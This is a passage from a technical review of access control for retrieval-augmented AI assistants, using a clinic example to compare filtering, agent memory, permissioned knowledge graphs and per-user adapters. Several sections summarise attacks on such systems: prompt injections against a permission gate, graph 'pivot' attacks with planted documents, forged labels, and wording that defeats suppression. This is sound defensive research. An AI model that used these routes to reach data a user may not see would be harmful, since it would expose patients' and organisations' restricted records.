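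Arceo and Narsing measured this failure with Recall@5, the share of the relevant passages that appear among the first five results. They fetched five times as many candidates as they needed, then removed the restricted ones. Recall@5 was 1.000 with 100 passages in the store, 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. No restricted passage got through at any size, but at 50,000 hardly any permitted ones did either. Recall fell in inverse proportion to the size of the store, probably because they used artificial embeddings in which different companies' documents were almost identical. Recall would plausibly fall in a real system too, but it would be unlikely to follow such a regular pattern.

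Pre-filtering avoids the problem in principle, but it can return too few passages with the approximate indexes that most vector stores use. Such an index links each embedding to its neighbours, and a search follows the links towards the best match instead of comparing the question with every passage. If the user isn't allowed to read most of the neighbours, the search can stop before it has found enough permitted passages. When a user may read only a small part of the store, it is often better to skip the index and compare the question with every permitted passage. For example, a user who may read 5% of a store of 50,000 passages has only 2,500 to search.

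Writing the permission into the database query does not guarantee pre-filtering either. Arceo and Narsing recommend pgvector, an extension that adds similarity search to PostgreSQL, as a store that can filter during the search. But according to pgvector's documentation, a query that uses an approximate index applies the filter after scanning the index. If 10% of rows satisfy the filter, the default of 40 candidates leaves about four results. Version 0.8.0 added scans that continue until they have found enough rows. Engineers have to test recall separately for users with narrow permissions, because an average over all users will hide the missing results.

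Separate indexes give the cleanest isolation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the forms that products offer, from namespaces (named compartments in one service) to a separate object or partition for each customer. Separate indexes suit a software company whose customers share no data, but they work poorly for a clinic, where the doctor, nurse and researcher may all see the diagnosis and each new combination of permissions requires another index or another copy of the data.

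Row-level security applies even if a developer forgets to filter, and with pgvector the same rule that protects a table of patients can protect a table of embedded passages. However, Espiritu and Cash (2026) showed in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* that a user who can send sufficiently flexible queries to a database can sometimes infer the contents of hidden rows.

Whichever method an organisation chooses, the embeddings need their own protection, because an attacker can recover approximate text from them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends setting separate access rights for the vector store and keeping the links between vectors and their source documents in a separately secured table.

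### What the 2026 tests measured

Researchers have published several leak rates for systems with and without permission checks, but not all of them measure the same event. *Authorization-First Retrieval* (Namboothiri, 2026) argues that the permission check must come before any learned component. It reports that retrieving first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised content in 86.1% of queries, and that checking first reduced this to zero.

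In their survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems, Liu and colleagues list the 86.1% as unauthorised passages *retrieved*, meaning that the search returned passages the user had no right to read. The figure is not the share of users who saw restricted text, and Liu and colleagues do not specify which component handled the passages next. Little harm follows if a trusted program discards the passages immediately after the search, but if an outside service re-ranks them first, or the program logs them, restricted text has already gone somewhere it shouldn't.

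The survey reports leaks in answers separately, at 41.3% and 29.5%, which Namboothiri detected by matching keywords. Checking permissions before retrieval reduced these to zero as well. Leaks on that scale mean that, in at least some of the configurations tested, restricted text reached the answering model. A working filter anywhere before the model would have prevented that, so these figures are evidence for filtering, but only weak evidence about whether to filter before or after the search.

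Arceo and Narsing measured how often retrieval returned another department's data, which is closer to what a clinic would worry about. They created three fictional departments (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each, and sent 300 questions from users in one department about another's documents. Without a gate, 98–100% of the questions returned at least one passage from the wrong department, but none did when a gate compared the user's attributes with the document's. They also tried 90 prompt injections, which are messages written to make a model ignore its instructions. Between 62% and 80% of these retrieved another department's data without the gate. None did with it, because the gate doesn't read the message and so can't be affected by its wording.

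*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared two designs on 50,000 documents belonging to 20 customers. The first imitated separate vector and permissions databases by keeping embeddings and permissions in separate tables and merging the results in application code. The second handled both in one PostgreSQL query. Over 1,000 queries, the first design leaked data in 0.2% of cases and the second in none.

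The 0.2% is two queries, and it came from filter bugs that Budigi and Sirigiri simulated, so it can't be used to estimate how often real systems leak. Liu and colleagues credit the zero to row-level security in the database engine, but the query that Budigi and Sirigiri print uses ordinary conditions that the application has to include each time, such as a match on the customer's ID. A developer can forget such a condition, which is the fault that the second design is supposed to rule out. A policy stored in the database would rule it out, but neither Budigi and Sirigiri nor Arceo and Narsing tested one. Budigi and Sirigiri also used an older version of pgvector, without the continuing scans, and did not measure recall, so they would not have detected missing results.

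All of these tests are small or synthetic, and their designers ran them. Liu and colleagues had some concern about independence in 109 of the 118 papers, because researchers almost always test their own defences against attacks they implemented themselves. This is less worrying for a gate than for a trained defence, because anyone can read the gate's rule and work out what it will do. The tests mainly show that the programmers connected the gate to every route into the model, and a clinic would have to confirm that again for its own system.

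### Speed

The check takes little time. In Arceo and Narsing's system, it added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Contacting the login server took about 14 of those, and evaluating the policy took less than one. The model then took three to seven seconds to answer through a commercial service, or about half a second on their own hardware.

Filters can even make a search faster. Budigi and Sirigiri's two designs both took about 0.9 milliseconds to search by similarity alone. When the search was restricted to one customer and certain categories, the single-query design took 0.46 milliseconds and the split design took 1.77. Budigi and Sirigiri don't expect one PostgreSQL database to handle hundreds of millions of documents. They suggest moving older documents to a specialised vector database, but that brings back the split between embeddings and permissions that they set out to remove.

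The number of permission checks can matter more than the speed of each one. With OpenFGA, a program can check each candidate document separately, or it can request a list of every document the user may read and keep only the candidates on it. The list works well for a researcher with access to 200 files, but checking 20 candidates is much quicker for a hospital administrator with access to two million.

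### Memory shared between audiences

An agent's memory needs a permission check as much as a document store does, but remarks in a conversation don't come with an access list. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) derives the list from who was present. It studies a personal agent that takes part in its owner's conversations and keeps one long-term memory of them. Each item in the memory has an audience A, the set of people present when the agent recorded it. The agent may use the item only if V ⊆ A, where V is the set of people present now. In other words, everyone present now must belong to the original audience.

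Suppose the agent belongs to the doctor, and the doctor and nurse discuss a patient's sleeping tablets in its presence. The remark's audience is {doctor, nurse}. The agent may recall the remark when the doctor is alone or with the nurse, but not when the clerk is there. The doctor can share it with the clerk too, which adds a second audience, {doctor, clerk}. The agent checks each audience separately, so it still withholds the remark when all three are present. If it can't identify someone in the conversation, it uses only public items.

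When an agent derives an item from several others, the new item's audience is the intersection of theirs, so only people allowed to see every source can see the result. This rule keeps the clerk from learning what is in the doctor's list of patients at risk of missing appointments. An agent compiled that list partly from the mental-health notes, which only the doctor may see, so the agent can't use the list to answer the clerk. In Liu's eight test cases, the intersection rule kept all eight derived items available to people entitled to them. A simpler rule, which refuses to store derived items, kept none available.

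The main experiment used 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people. Liu gave the same questions to an agent that searched its whole memory and to two that applied the audience rule, one with a flat store and the other with a graph of relationships. The first agent put at least one forbidden item into 82,266 of its 100,000 contexts. The other two assembled 200,000 contexts in total, none of which contained a forbidden item.

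The gate did not reduce recall. The gated agents scored 0.972 on Recall@5 for items that the people present were entitled to see, against 0.674 for the unrestricted search. The unrestricted search scored lower because facts about other people, on the same subject, took up places among its top five results. On one type of question, eight such distractors reduced its score from 0.974 to 0.616, while the gated agents stayed at 0.974 because the distractors never entered the ranking. Giving each conversation its own memory, which amounts to using separate indexes, also prevented leaks but scored only 0.740, because it lost facts that the same people were entitled to recall later.

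Liu's result supports gating in general more than pre-filtering in particular. The experiment included a post-filtering agent that ranked 20 candidates and then removed the forbidden ones. Like the gated agents, it leaked nothing, and its recall matched theirs exactly in every history, because eight distractors could never fill a list of 20. Arceo and Narsing's post-filter failed because their distractors filled the whole candidate list. Post-filtering works as long as the candidate list is longer than the run of forbidden items near the top, which becomes harder to know in advance as a store grows.

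Liu built the histories to contain competing facts about different people, so the 82% does not estimate how often real assistants mix up audiences. The zero follows from the rule, provided the software identifies everyone correctly and checks every route into the context. Liu also looked for answers that gave one person's details as another's, and found seven in 9,984 answers from the unrestricted agent and none from the gated agents. These were too few for the planned statistical test to confirm a difference.

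### Permissions that change after indexing

A search index's copy of the permissions is correct only until someone changes the originals. How long the error lasts depends on what changed. If a nurse leaves the cardiology team and the index lists the team rather than its members, the change takes effect as soon as the login service stops listing the nurse as a member. If a doctor removes the whole team from one document's access list, its members can still find the document through the index until the permissions are next copied. If the copy is made nightly, the error lasts 12 hours on average and up to 24.

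Budigi and Sirigiri measured a delay of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's details and updating its embedding when the two are in separate tables, and no delay when one transaction changes both. But a single transaction keeps permissions current only if people set them in the database. If staff manage access in SharePoint, the database holds a copy that can be a day old however quickly the database writes it, which is a separate and much larger problem.

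The third step of the pipeline guards against this. The program uses the copied permissions to narrow the search, then checks the few remaining candidates with the live permissions service before it fetches any text. This live check stops any document that the copy wrongly admits. A user who has just gained access to a document will still miss it if the copy has not yet been updated, but that delay is only an inconvenience and exposes no restricted data.

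Even a live check only reflects permissions at the moment it runs. In Liu's design, the agent takes one snapshot of the permissions for each call to the model. Any later change applies from the next call, and a retry counts as a new call. In long conversations, text already in the context stays there after the user loses access to its source, so Arceo and Narsing recheck authorisation at every turn.

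Deleting a document doesn't always remove its data immediately either. Some vector databases only mark an embedding as deleted. Liu and colleagues cite work by Chakraborttii and colleagues (2026) showing that the embedding can remain in the index, with its text partly recoverable, until someone rebuilds the index. A clinic that has to erase a patient's data should also schedule a rebuild.

### Questions over tables

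Many questions can't be answered by retrieving a document. When the clerk asks how many unpaid accounts the clinic has, the assistant must write a database query, run it and report the result. The gate has no passage to check, and it can't determine which permissions apply until the system has worked out which tables, rows and columns the question involves.

*Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) proposes three checks outside the model: whether the user may access the person or organisation they ask about, whether they may use that area of data, and which fields the system should mask. The checks come before the query runs, and sometimes before the assistant has settled which person the user means. If the clerk asks about "Mr Chen" and the clinic has two patients of that name, an assistant that offers both reveals that both are patients. It should check the clerk's permissions first and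 offer only patients the clerk may access.

Ahmed tested the design on 21 questions from users in four roles, with two synthetic databases. A baseline agent that turned each question straight into a query broke the access policy seven times, and the staged agent never did. The staged agent handled 95% of the questions correctly, counting justified refusals as correct, against 43% for the baseline. On questions that both agents answered, both were 90% accurate, so the gain came from refusing and asking for clarification at the right times. This evidence is thin because the baseline had no permission check, and both agents received the same ready-made interpretation of each question, which removed the step where a language model is most likely to go wrong.

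A simpler safeguard is to run every query under the user's own database account, so that row-level security applies whatever query the model writes. This stops the model from reading forbidden rows, but it can make totals misleading. If a nurse with access to 40 patients asks how many of the clinic's patients have diabetes, the database counts only among those 40 and might return six, which is the wrong answer for the clinic. Ahmed's options for a partly authorised request are to refuse it, to ask the user to narrow it, or to return the permitted part with an explanation. The last is probably best here, as long as the assistant says that the count covers only the 40 patients the nurse can access.

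## The case for permissions stored in a knowledge graph

Document-level access control releases or withholds each document whole. If a visit summary gives the billing code in one line and a remark about therapy in the next, a clerk gets both or neither unless someone splits the file. Supporters of permissioned knowledge graphs would store the code and the remark as separate facts in one database, along with the access rules. Every query, whether from a clerk or from an assistant working for the clerk, would then return only the permitted part of the graph.

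### The clinic as a small graph

A knowledge graph consists of nodes, relations and properties. Nodes stand for things, such as a patient or a visit. Relations are named arrows from one node to another. Properties are values attached to a node or a relation, such as the length of a visit. Five relations are enough for the clinic:

- Patient 7 → *had* → Visit 12
- Patient 7 → *diagnosed with* → Depression
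- Visit 12 → *billed as* → the billing code
- Visit 12 → *recorded in* → Note 31, the mental-health note
- Visit 12 → *conducted by* → Dr Osei

Suppose the assistant looks for everything it can reach from Patient 7 by following at most two arrows. In Cypher, a common graph query language, the request is `MATCH (p:Patient {id: 7})-[*1..2]->(x) RETURN x`. The same query returns different results for different users.

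| Part of the graph | Doctor | Billing clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Visit 12, with its date and length | Returned | Returned |
| Billing code | Returned | Returned |
| Dr Osei | Returned | Returned |
| Note 31 and the arrow to it | Returned | Vanish |
| Arrow from Patient 7 to Depression | Returned | Vanishes |
| Depression | Returned | Not reached |

The doctor gets five nodes and the clerk gets three. The clinic's catalogue of conditions, including the Depression node, is open to all staff. Only the arrow from Patient 7 to that node is secret, and a graph can hide just that arrow.

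Neo4j, which makes a widely used graph database, describes a similar clinic in *Fine-grained access control (example)*. An administrator can grant or deny each role the right to find a type of node, follow a type of relation or read a single property. The doctor can read everything except home addresses, while the receptionist sees patients' personal details but no symptoms, diseases or diagnoses.

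When a rule hides a value, Neo4j returns a blank instead of an error, just as it would if the value had never been recorded. An "access denied" message would reveal that the value exists. But an assistant that receives a blank may tell a clerk that a patient has no diagnosis, so the application has to tell the model that its results may be incomplete.

A user who can't see the diagnosis arrow can sometimes still infer the diagnosis. The researcher in Neo4j's example can't follow that arrow but can go from patients to their symptoms and from symptoms to diseases. The example uses this path to rank the diseases that patients under 25 are most likely to have.

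### Permissions as relations

A graph can also store the ties that relationship-based access control relies on, such as which nurse is treating which patient. The best-known system of this kind is Zanzibar, which checks permissions for Google Drive, Calendar, YouTube and other Google services. It stores each permission as a relation tuple of the form `object#relation@user` (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, *Zanzibar*, 2019). The user can be one person or everyone who has a given relation to another object, such as the members of a group.

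Three tuples would give a nurse called Nadia access to Patient 7's record:

- `record:patient7#viewer@group:careteam7#member`
- `group:careteam7#member@group:wardnurses#member`
- `group:wardnurses#member@nadia`

To check whether Nadia may view the record, Zanzibar looks up the record's viewers and finds the members of the care team. It then looks up the care team and finds the ward nurses, and looks up the ward nurses and finds Nadia. If she leaves the ward, an administrator deletes the third tuple and she loses all the access to records that depended on it. General rules save the clinic from writing a tuple for every case. One rule makes every editor of a document a viewer too, and another gives a document the same viewers as its folder.

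By 2019 Zanzibar stored more than two trillion of these permissions and handled millions of checks a second, 95% of them within 10 milliseconds, according to Pang and colleagues. Speed matters for retrieval because one page of search results often needs tens or hundreds of checks. These are Google's figures for its own system, but they come from years of daily use, and no other design in this section has comparable evidence.

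The order of changes also matters. Suppose the doctor removes the clerk from a shared file's list of readers and then asks the nurse to add details from therapy. The permissions and the file are on different servers, and each server may hold a slightly old copy. If the system checks the new text against the old list, the clerk can read the details the doctor meant to withhold. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. It also arises if the doctor removes the clerk from a folder and the nurse then moves files into it, but the files inherit the folder's readers before the removal takes effect.

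Zanzibar prevents this with timestamps. When the nurse saves the new text, Zanzibar issues a token containing the current time, and the application stores the token with the text. Any later check on that text has to use permissions at least as recent as the token. If T stands for the time of each event, then

T(removal) < T(new text) ≤ T(permissions used in the check)

so the check must take account of the removal. The rule sets only a minimum. Zanzibar can therefore answer most checks from a nearby copy that is a few seconds old, without asking servers around the world for the latest version. The clerk may still be able to open the old text for a moment after the removal, but the clerk could already read that.

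Oso, which sells a competing product, argues in *Google Zanzibar Isn't Flexible* that some rules don't fit the form of a tuple. Purpose is a good example, because a tuple contains an object, a relation and a user but not the reason for access. The clinic could define two relations, *viewer for treatment* and *viewer for research*, and give the doctor only the first for the mental-health note. That would express the legal rule L(u, d, p), as long as the doctor declares the purpose honestly.

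### Policies as part of the data

Zanzibar stores permissions as a graph but leaves the files they protect in other systems. Fluree, a company that makes a graph database, puts both in one store. In its database a policy is a node that specifies which properties, classes or individual items it applies to and whether it covers viewing or changing them, according to Fluree's *Cookbook*. The policy also includes a query that determines whether to allow access, as Fluree's *Writing Policies* explains. When a request arrives, the database follows a relation from the user to a class of policies, loads those policies and applies them to one fact at a time.

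In Fluree's worked example, a policy hides salaries from everyone except managers, so an engineer who requests two colleagues' records gets their names and job titles but not their salaries. Because the policies are ordinary data, an administrator can use an ordinary query to list those that apply to billing clerks. A policy without a target runs on every fact a query touches, which takes time, so Fluree's *Policy Enforcement* advises limiting each policy to particular properties or classes.

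When permissions are stored as data, changing the data can change who has access. If treating a patient entitles a nurse to the patient's record, anyone who can add a *treats* relation can grant access to that record. The clinic therefore has to control who may add these relations as strictly as it controls who may read the record.

Rules can also use the source and sensitivity of a fact. For a user u and a fact f about a patient, a rule might permit access when all three of these hold:

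- u treats the patient;
- sensitivity(f) ≤ clearance(u);
- source(f) is one of the sources open to u.

Suppose the family doctor's referral letter and the mental-health note both mention the patient's depression. The nurse may read the letter but not the note. If the graph stores the diagnosis once for each source, the nurse gets it from the letter. If the program that builds the graph merges the two entries and records only the note as the source, the nurse loses a fact needed for the job. A conclusion that depends on both documents would need the intersection rule that Liu applied to an agent's memory.

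IndyKite, which sells access control built on Neo4j's database, combines relations with this kind of metadata, according to a customer profile published by Neo4j. Each property can record where a value came from, when the system captured it and how sensitive it is, and rules can test all of these. AI agents are also nodes in the graph. An agent has no permissions of its own, and each action carries a chain that leads back through any other agents to the person who made the request. A doctor may have access to a patient's whole record, while an appointment-booking agent working for that doctor gets only the calendar. Franz's graph database, AllegroGraph, can also attach security attributes to individual facts and filter on them.

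The performance claims for these products come from their vendors. Fluree's *Why GenAI Security Starts at the Data Layer* (2026) claims that data keeps its policies "regardless of where it is stored, processed, or accessed". That can hold only while a program that applies the policies controls access to the data. Once a model has the text in its context, or a clerk has pasted it into an email, Fluree can no longer enforce its policies on it. Some researchers therefore prefer labels that follow data after it is read. Fluree also claims that an application receives each answer together with the policies applied to the query, which would be useful for audits. In the IndyKite profile, the company's staff describe how two manufacturers, Rockwell Automation and PACCAR, connected scattered records, but the profile gives no figures for prevented leaks.

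### Rules that fail quietly

Detailed rules are easy to get slightly wrong. Neo4j's *Limitations* warns that a rule denying access has no effect when its condition doesn't match. Suppose the clinic lets clerks read all notes except those whose type is "mental health". If a doctor leaves the type blank or misspells it, the exception doesn't apply and the clerk can read the note. Neo4j recommends granting access only to what a role needs, so a note with a blank type stays hidden. New properties also stay hidden until someone grants access to them.

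Similarity search causes a different problem, because Neo4j's text and vector indexes run on separate search software, where the database can't check its access rules against each entry. It therefore excludes any result that might break a rule. In one of Neo4j's examples, an administrator hides all surnames. An ordinary query for first names containing "ndy" still finds Sandy, Andy and Mandy, but a text index covering both names returns nobody, because the database can't tell which name produced the match. Neo4j states that vector indexes behave the same way. This protects the hidden data, but an assistant that finds its starting points through such an index could miss much of what the user may read. Complex rules on a large graph can also slow queries considerably.

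### When a search steps from a permitted item to a forbidden one

Many systems combine vector search with a graph. The search finds a few relevant passages, a program identifies the people, products and places named in them, and the system follows relations from those names to collect more material for the model. This helps with questions whose answers are spread over several documents. It also creates the main technical problem for this view, because the system may check permissions on the passages it starts from but not on the material it reaches through the graph.

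In the clinic, the clerk's question might retrieve a permitted appointment entry that names Dr Osei. The program then finds Dr Osei in the graph and follows the arrows to other documents that name the doctor, including the mental-health note. It reaches the note in two steps, through an appointment and a name that are not secret.

Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured how often this happens. He divided each of three collections among several tenants (departments or other groups whose data the system should keep apart) and gave every document a sensitivity level. He then asked questions as a user from one tenant and counted the items in the model's context that belonged to another tenant or were too sensitive for that user.

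| Collection | Queries with a leak | Forbidden items per query, on average | Leaks after adding the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company, 1,000 documents | 95.4% | 16.0 of 110 | None |
| Enron, 50,000 emails | 69.5% | 7.1 of 45 | None |
| Annual reports of 20 companies | 8.5% | 0.4 of 39 | None |

The figures for the invented company are for ordinary questions. Vector search alone, with a filter for the user's tenant, leaked nothing in any collection, so the leaks came from following relations in the graph. Every leak took two steps, from a permitted passage to a shared name and then to a forbidden passage. Thornton attributes the large differences between collections to how many names the tenants share. The sensitivity labels were partly artificial, because he assigned them to the Enron emails by keyword and the annual reports are public documents.

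An attacker who can add documents to the shared store can plant text that mentions the same names as restricted records, which makes the text and the records neighbours in the graph. With no more than 20 planted passages, every test question leaked. But planting added little, since pointed questions leaked 19.4 items on average without it and 20.5 with it. More than half of the ordinary questions that leaked did so without passing through any of the names that Thornton had deliberately shared between departments. An incidental match, such as the same date or sum of money in two documents, was enough.

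Not every forbidden item in the context reaches the answer. Thornton gave several language models contexts that contained forbidden items and scored how much the names from those items appeared in their answers. The scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.32, and scores for forbidden facts were at most 0.07. Retrieval therefore leaked forbidden items much more often than the models disclosed them to the user, though a supporter of strict gates would still count each retrieval leak as a failure.

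### Checking every hop

Thornton's remedy is per-hop authorisation, which repeats the permission check on every node that the search reaches. User u may have node v only if

tenant(v) = tenant(u) and sensitivity(v) ≤ clearance(u)

The check stopped all measured leaks and added less than a millisecond of delay. As with the document gates, the rule ensures this result if the software works, but the test also shows that one check in the right place covers the whole route.

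The software Thornton tested follows all the relations and removes forbidden nodes at the end, rather than stopping when it reaches one. He considers this equally secure, but the two methods can give different results. Suppose the mental-health note links to a public leaflet on antidepressants. If the search passes through the note and deletes it afterwards, the clerk still sees the leaflet, which suggests what the note is about. Stopping at the note would prevent the search from finding the leaflet by that route.

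The check also removes permitted items. Shared names have no tenant label, so they all fail the check, and the number of permitted items in the context fell from 94 to 56. Thornton concedes that this amounts to switching off shared names. He proposes, but has not tested, labelling each name with every tenant whose documents mention it, letting the search pass through names that appear in the user's own tenant's documents, and checking the documents the search reaches. This version would also need a check on relations, because his system gives the model up to three relations along with each name, and a relation such as *diagnosed with* can be as sensitive as a document.

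Supporters of permissioned graphs can fairly reply that the experiment didn't test their design. Thornton used the free edition of Neo4j, which lacks the role-based rules described above, and his program could read the entire graph. In a database that applies the user's own permissions to each query, the search can't pass through a hidden note. The experiment shows what goes wrong when an application logs in with full rights and leaves access control to an earlier step.

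### Tests with wrong labels

In the same paper, Thornton tested the check with faulty labels in two experiments. In the first, Thornton randomly changed the sensitivity level on up to 5% of the nodes in the graph. In the second, an attacker inserted documents and forged the tenant label on some of them, at rates of up to 10%. The check let nothing through in either experiment.

These results are weaker than they sound. Thornton attributes the first to the tenant labels, which do most of the filtering and which he left intact. This explains why nothing leaked between tenants. But the check would let through a restricted document in the user's own tenant if an error marked it as public, so a count of zero probably means that the test didn't judge such documents by their true labels. The clinic would depend on the labels that restrict access within a tenant, since its doctor, nurse and clerk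 all work for one organisation with the same patients. The forgery experiment changed only the attacker's own documents and left the labels on genuine records correct. Thornton acknowledges that targeted forgery could defeat the check and recommends that the system assign labels, rather than the person uploading the document.

Neither experiment tests the more likely case, in which a real record is accidentally labelled with the wrong tenant. KMWorld's *Securing Your Internal Knowledge Amidst Shadow AI* describes how some organisations use software to extract the labels from documents and load them into the graph. Any labels the software gets wrong then become access rules.

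### How much independent evidence exists

There is very little evidence for storing permissions in a knowledge graph. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selected 135 studies published up to April 2026, of which 56 were mainly about defences. Its discussion of access control names two defences that work by authorisation, and describes only Thornton's as checking each step through a graph. The survey also found no common test for comparing defences. Thornton works alone and tested his own defence, although he has published the code so that others can repeat the work.

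Research on attacks shows why better tests are needed. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that systems using a graph may leak less of the original text than ordinary retrieval but are much more vulnerable to attacks that extract entities and the relations between them. In the clinic, the arrow from Patient 7 to Depression would disclose the diagnosis even if none of the note's text leaked.

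## The case for building permissions into the model

Gates and permissioned graphs control what a model reads, so they can't protect a record once the model has been trained on it. Many organisations want to train on their records anyway, because a model can learn things from a whole collection that it won't learn from a few retrieved passages. The clinic, for example, might want an assistant that writes discharge summaries in the house format, with the doctors' usual abbreviations and follow-up plans. Researchers who favour building permissions into the model let restricted data change its weights, then use each person's permissions to decide which weights the model runs with, or how it uses them.

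### Why retrieval may not be enough

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) lists several weaknesses of retrieval. The program has to find every relevant passage without adding too many irrelevant ones, the passages have to fit in the prompt, and reading them slows each answer. Models also make less use of material in the middle of a long prompt than of material near its start and end. Training on the data instead avoids these limits. In the paper's experiments, each set of added weights covered more than 50 million tokens on average.

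One example is a hospital where a cardiologist and a finance officer both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer draws on appointment notes and patient records, while the finance officer's draws on payroll and supply costs and reveals nothing about individual patients. A database query would calculate this average exactly, whereas a trained model might get it wrong. The case for training is stronger in writing, coding and clinical judgement, where the useful knowledge is spread over thousands of documents.

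Fleshman and colleagues did not compare their method with permission-checked retrieval, though they accept that combining the two could be useful. Jayaraman and colleagues, who built a similar system, also left retrieval out of their experiments. So there is little evidence of how much a clinic would gain by training on restricted records.

### Isolation and suppression

A designer can keep a learned fact out of an answer by isolation or by suppression. Under isolation, the forbidden data never shaped the weights that are active when the model answers. Suppose the clinic trains one set of added weights on the mental-health notes and leaves it switched off for the nurse. The model can't repeat a note, however the nurse words a question, because none of the active weights were trained on the notes. A leak would require a mistake elsewhere, such as a login under the wrong name or a note misfiled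 with the diagnoses.

Under suppression, the forbidden data has shaped the active weights or is in the prompt, and a safeguard has to stop the model from disclosing it. The clinic might train one model on everything, then train it further or adjust its computation so that it doesn't reveal the notes to the nurse. The model still has the information, so the protection fails if the nurse finds a wording that gets the model to reveal it. Anyone who copies the weights can also remove the safeguard and look for the information, though researchers disagree about how fully such data can be extracted or unlearned.

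### One adapter for each data set

Adapters are the usual way to achieve isolation. Most of the systems described here use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses

W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the number in W. Switching the adapter off removes BA and restores the original layer exactly.

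AdapterSwap works in five steps:

1. An engineer divides the data so that everything in one part has the same access rule, and splits large parts further to keep training short.
2. The engineer trains one adapter on each part, without changing the base model.
3. When a question arrives, a program ranks the adapters by how closely the question resembles samples of each one's data.
4. The program removes the adapters that the user may not use.
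5. The model answers with the best remaining adapter switched on.

Fleshman and colleagues tested this on more than a million web pages from 21 sites, treating each site as a separate access category. They gave each model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

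| Base model | User may use every adapter | Adapter for that site withheld | Two best-ranked adapters averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

Without the right adapter, perplexity was about four to 22 times higher. These figures measure how much an unauthorised user fails to get, but the security comes from the design. The one small exception is the ranking program, which learns from samples of every part of the data, including restricted parts. It can affect only the choice among adapters that the user may use.

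Isolation also makes deletion practical. If a patient's record must be deleted, the clinic retrains only the adapter that learned from it. Fleshman and colleagues found that this takes up to 80 times less compute than fine-tuning on the whole collection again. When they deleted pages and retrained, perplexity on those pages rose from 1.4–2.9 to 11.9–25.8.

AC-LoRA, by Lazier, Dhar and colleagues (2025), also keeps a separate adapter for each restricted data set. It can use several permitted adapters for one question, giving more weight to those whose documents most resemble the question.

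FlexOlmo (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses larger components. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of the model's sub-networks, called experts. Each data owner trains an expert on its own computers and contributes the expert instead of the data. If an owner later withdraws, the operator can run the model without that expert and without retraining the rest. Ai2 designed this for organisations that want to pool data on their own terms, but an operator could in principle also include or exclude experts for each user.

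### A definition of correct enforcement

Jayaraman and colleagues gave this approach a formal definition in their work on permissioned models. They start from security domains, each a collection of records that require identical credentials. Let W_s be the parameters that training on domain s changed, and let S_u be the set of domains that user u may access. The parameters open to the user are then

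W(S_u) = the union of W_s over every s in S_u

A response is "relevant" to S_u if the model generated it using only W(S_u) and parameters that no domain changed. Access control is correctly enforced if and only if every response to each user u is relevant to S_u. With one adapter per domain, the proof is short. The login system determines S_u, the user can't alter it, and a table maps each domain to its adapter, so no forbidden adapter ever runs. As with a gate, ordinary software makes the access decision by lookup, but the lookup selects weights instead of documents. The table could also take the purpose as an input, so the doctor would get one set of adapters for treatment and another for research.

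Under this definition, whether an answer is correct depends on where it came from, not what it contains. If a referral letter and a mental-health note both mention a patient's depression, and the nurse may read only the letter, an answer based on the letter counts as correct, which seems right. But if someone has pasted a sentence from the note into the billing data, the billing adapter can repeat it to the clerk, and that counts as correct too.

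To check that software does what the proof assumes, Jayaraman and colleagues propose a measure called access advantage. An auditor asks questions drawn from data that u may access, first as u and then as v, a user whose domains don't overlap with u's. The system passes if

E[relv(q, S_u) ⊖ relv(q, S_v)] ≥ α

Here E is the average over questions q, relv scores how well the response reflects the given domains, ⊖ is a suitable kind of difference, and α is a threshold between 0 and 1.

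They calculate it in two ways. The Utility Gap Index is the change in answer quality when the auditor swaps the right adapter for a wrong one. The Domain Distinguishability Index borrows from membership inference, a family of attacks that try to tell whether a model trained on a given record. The auditor switches on the billing adapter, for instance, and shows the model training records from billing and from the mental-health notes. If the model always predicts the billing records more confidently, the index is 1, and if the auditor can only guess which is which, it is 0.5. (This is the version known as AUC.)

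The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with public datasets of exam questions, factual questions and news stories, divided by subject into three to ten domains. With one domain active, the distinguishability index was between 0.93 and 1.00 for every dataset and attack. The utility gap was smaller and varied more. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of word-for-word correct answers was up to about 50 percentage points higher with the right adapter than with a wrong one.

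These domains were subjects such as biology and chemistry, which are easier to tell apart than the types of records a clinic keeps. Diagnoses, bills and therapy notes describe the same patients and visits, so the scores would probably be lower for a clinic even if the software switched adapters perfectly.

### One measure, two readings

A higher distinguishability index means better separation between domains, but it can also mean weaker privacy. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) built a related adapter system and measured an average index of 0.65 on three SimpleQA subjects. Jayaraman and colleagues would read that as weak separation. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues consider it too high, because anything above 0.5 helps an outsider work out which records an adapter trained on. They conclude that their system does not guarantee privacy.

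The readings conflict because they concern different people. An auditor wants clear evidence that only the billing adapter is active for the clerk. A patient may not want anyone who uses an adapter to be able to test whether it learned from their record. Such a test is harmless if the user is allowed to read all the training records. It is a serious problem if the user is the clinic's researcher, who might use an adapter trained on full patient files to study general patterns but isn't entitled to know who the patients are. The safest policy is to let people use an adapter only if they are allowed to open everything in its training data. The clinic would therefore need to train the researcher's adapter on records with identifying details removed.

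### Ten data sets and 1,023 combinations

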